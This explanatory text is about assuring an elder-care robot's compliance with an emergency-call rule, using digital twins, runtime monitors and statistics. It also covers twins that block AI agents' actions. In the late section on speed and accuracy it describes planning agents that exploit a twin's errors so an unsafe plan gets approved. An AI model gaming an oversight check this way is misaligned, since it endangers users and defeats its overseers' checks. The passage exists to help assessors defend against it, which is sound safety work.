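Neither the EU's performance requirements for automated driving nor Article 9 of the AI Act requires a formal link between the simulation and the rule, and the published summaries of the UN rules don't mention one. A manufacturer can therefore meet a requirement for a credible simulator and still check the wrong variable. For example, it might measure a car's reaction from the moment the traffic light changes, when the rule concerns the moment the light becomes visible. The assessor has to ask for the trace mapping, since the law may not require it.

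### Signs of a weak report

Suppose the makers summarise their results like this: "In 10,000 simulated evenings, ALMI complied with R3' 99.9 percent of the time. Our digital twin is accurate to two centimetres."

The summary omits how often the rule's trigger occurred. If the user falls on one evening in 200, R3' would have applied on only about 50 of the 10,000 evenings. A compliance rate of 99.9 percent means ten evenings had a violation, so ALMI would have broken the rule after ten of about 50 falls, or about 20 percent. The assessor should ask for the number of falls, how many led to each branch of R3', and how many runs ended without a verdict.

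The two-centimetre accuracy figure probably comes from a test of ALMI's movements, which is weak evidence for R3'. A twin validated for one purpose needs new evidence if it is used for another.

The scenario distribution also needs a source. If the makers can't say why one evening in 200 contains a fall, or why most falls occur in the living room, the assessor could ask them to recalculate the result with other plausible figures. If the conclusion then changes from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", it depends on their guess.

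Thresholds are suspicious if the makers chose them after seeing the data. Suppose the largest difference between the real and simulated delays was 43 seconds, and the makers accept differences of up to 45 seconds. If they chose 45 afterwards, the twin could hardly have failed. A dated test plan would show whether they chose the threshold beforehand, and should also state how many series of runs they planned. If ALMI calls late after 1.6 percent of falls, a series of 100 falls has about a 20 percent chance of containing no late call. Makers who run five series have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one series without a late call to report.

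Finally, the assessor should find out who built the robot's guardrail, the twin and the monitor. If the same developer built all three, one misunderstanding of R3' can affect them all, and their results will agree because they share the error. An outsider can test the monitor with little effort by writing ten short traces by hand. One might contain an unconscious user and no call, and another a refusal followed by a call after 20 seconds. If the monitor misses either violation, its verdicts on the 3,000 simulated falls provide little evidence of compliance. The outsider should also choose some falls for the twin to simulate, because hand-written traces don't test the trace mapping.

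### Monitoring the real system

Once ALMI is in use in the flat, its makers can run the same monitor on records from there and compare the results with the twin's predictions. But these records may contain only the falls that ALMI detected, so the makers need another source of data on falls, such as an alarm pendant, a carer's diary or ambulance records.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires automated vehicles to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and certain lane changes, with the time, position and software version. This helps in investigating an accident, but the list doesn't include the colour of traffic lights or the distance to a cyclist, so nobody could use it alone to check whether a car had run a red light. ALMI's makers should therefore work out what data they need to check R3' before they decide what to store. Keeping only events and times would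 protect the user's privacy better than keeping video, but nobody could then check whether ALMI had misheard her.

Real falls are also too rare to confirm a low violation rate for one person. If the user falls about twice a year and ALMI calls in time after both falls, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of late calls is still 78 percent. With 500 similar users, a year would provide about 900 falls, and having no late calls would lower the bound to about 0.3 percent. However, that bound would apply to the average across users, so ALMI could still usually be late in one flat.

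The makers can learn faster from everyday events. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety cases for collaborative robots that change with the evidence, using performance indicators taken from the case itself. It notes that such cases are still rarely used in practice. For R3', one indicator could be how long the user takes to answer ordinary questions. Suppose the case assumes that only 1 percent of her answers take more than a minute, but 6 of her last 100 did. If the assumption were correct and her answers were independent, 6 or more slow answers in 100 would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The makers should then reopen the case without waiting for her to fall.

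#### When the twin and the flat disagree

Suppose the twin predicts a call after 2 minutes 30 seconds, but the real call comes after 4 minutes 20 seconds. The makers can replay the evening in the twin and replace the simulated steps with the recorded ones, one at a time. If most of the difference disappears when they use the user's real answering time, the fault is probably in the simulated user. If it disappears when they use ALMI's real route, they should look at the map and the simulated wheels.

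They can then correct the twin, but they can't use the same evening to validate the correction. They also have to repeat the 3,000 simulated falls, because the old estimate came from a twin they now know to be wrong. The late call is still a violation, whatever the corrected twin predicts.

Other changes can also make part of the evidence obsolete:

| Change | What no longer holds | What the makers have to do |
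|---|---|---|
| Engineers install a new speech recogniser | Results that depend on how ALMI understands answers | Test it on recorded answers and simulate new falls |
| The user becomes more confused | The model of the user, and perhaps the scenario distribution | Collect new recordings, validate the simulated user again and simulate new falls |
| A relative moves the sofa | Results that depend on ALMI's routes and what it can see | Update the simulated flat and repeat the falls that the change could affect |
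| Stakeholders shorten the limit from four minutes to three | The verdicts and margins | Run a new monitor on the stored traces |
| Engineers change the planning software | The proof about the design and the estimated violation rate | Repeat the FDR check and simulate new falls |

An assurance case makes this easier because it shows which claims depend on which evidence, but it's easy to forget to update it. Yan and colleagues point out that a change to a system often doesn't trigger new formal checks, so the case may still cite proofs about an old version. Their method lets software repeat the checks and update the case automatically. If the requirements change, a person first has to write the new ones in the structured language. Nobody has a comparable way to automatically renew evidence about people.

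### Twins that check actions before they happen

Some robots change their own plans or settings while they work, so their makers can't test every version beforehand. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes a control loop for such robots called MAPLE-K. The robot monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change, checks whether the change is safe (the "Legitimate" step), and only then carries it out. All the steps share a store of knowledge. The paper lists continued compliance with norms in changing situations as an open challenge, so a robot with the "Legitimate" step doesn't necessarily check rules like R3'.

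RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, uses this loop. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, built a twin for the project that warns of unfamiliar situations. It supports the monitoring and analysis steps and leaves the approval of plans to "Legitimate". The twin is a neural network that predicts the robot's next movements and then tries to reconstruct its own prediction. A large reconstruction error suggests a situation unlike those in its training data. The threshold for a warning is

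τ = μ + kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on normal data, and *k* sets the sensitivity (3, for example).

Isaku and colleagues tested the twin on a simulated ship and on an indoor robot from PAL Robotics, which also makes ALMI's TIAGo. They created unfamiliar situations by adding wind, waves and currents for the ship and sensor noise for the robot. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar case, the twin would tell which was which up to 98 percent of the time for the ship and 96 percent for the robot. But it was confident in all its classifications for the robot, which the researchers regard as a sign of possible overconfidence.

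An unfamiliar situation is also different from a violation. ALMI may take an unusual route around a visitor while complying with every rule, or it may break a rule in a familiar way by ignoring a fallen user as it did yesterday. A warning is therefore a reason to look more closely, but too many would be impractical to investigate. If a twin checked ALMI once a minute and wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal minutes, it would produce about 70 false alarms a day.

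#### A proposal for buildings

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a digital twin that could block an agent's actions. Several AI agents might control one office building on behalf of its operator, its tenants and the electricity grid. The agents could negotiate with each other, but no command would reach the heating or cooling equipment until the twin had checked it against the building's rules.

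In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid's agent asks the building at 13:20 to reduce its power demand that afternoon. The building has 60 seconds to commit. The building operator's agent proposes to save 150 kilowatts by raising the cooling water temperature by three degrees. An entrenched rule, which the agents can't change by agreement, limits occupied rooms to 28 degrees. The twin predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with an error of up to one degree either way. It blocks the command because the temperature could reach 28.5 degrees.

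The operator's agent then proposes a smaller change, with some cooling in advance. The twin now predicts 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 at the upper end of the range, and accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request. The plan provides the 120 kilowatts the grid needed.

The example depends on the twin's accuracy. With an error of 1.2 degrees, the upper end would be 28.1, and the twin would have to refuse the second plan too. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the one-degree error is only illustrative and that real errors are commonly larger. Detailed physics models would be too slow for the 60-second limit, so the twin has to use a simplified one. The proposal includes a log of every decision, an appeal to human auditors and compensation for wrongful refusals. It is a research agenda, and nobody has tested the complete system in a building.

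van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, make a similar case on behalf of an industry group. They want a twin to validate each action before an agent can carry it out, and write that digital twins already work this way in hospitals, factories and power plants. They give no test results, so an assessor can't tell from their account how often such a twin blocks a harmless action or permits a harmful one.

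#### Speed, accuracy and duties to act

For ALMI, a twin could check whether a planned route keeps the robot at least 50 centimetres from the user. If the check takes two seconds and the user walks at one metre per second, she may be two metres from where the twin assumed she was. To allow for this, the twin would have to reject any route that comes within 2.5 metres of her, which is hardly possible in a small kitchen. A fast sensor that stops the wheels would protect her better.

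An agent that revises its plans until one passes may end up with a plan that passes only because of an error in the twin. Suppose ALMI's planner generates 1,000 routes, and the twin misclassifies one unsafe route as safe because it has a door in the wrong place. If that route is also the shortest, the planner will choose it, and the twin will have approved a dangerous route despite classifying 99.9 percent of the routes correctly. Ghoroghi makes the same point about buildings, where agents may exploit a model's errors, so its average accuracy is not enough.

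Blocking an action is safest when doing nothing is harmless. An office can usually leave its cooling system as it is while the agents look for another plan, but if a twin wrongly blocks ALMI's emergency call, the user remains on the floor. The twin also has nothing to check if ALMI never proposes a call. To enforce the four-minute duty in R3', the makers would need a separate timer that starts when the robot detects the fall and places the call if ALMI hasn't done so in time. The timer would also need the user's answer, because R3' forbids the call for a minute if she refuses.
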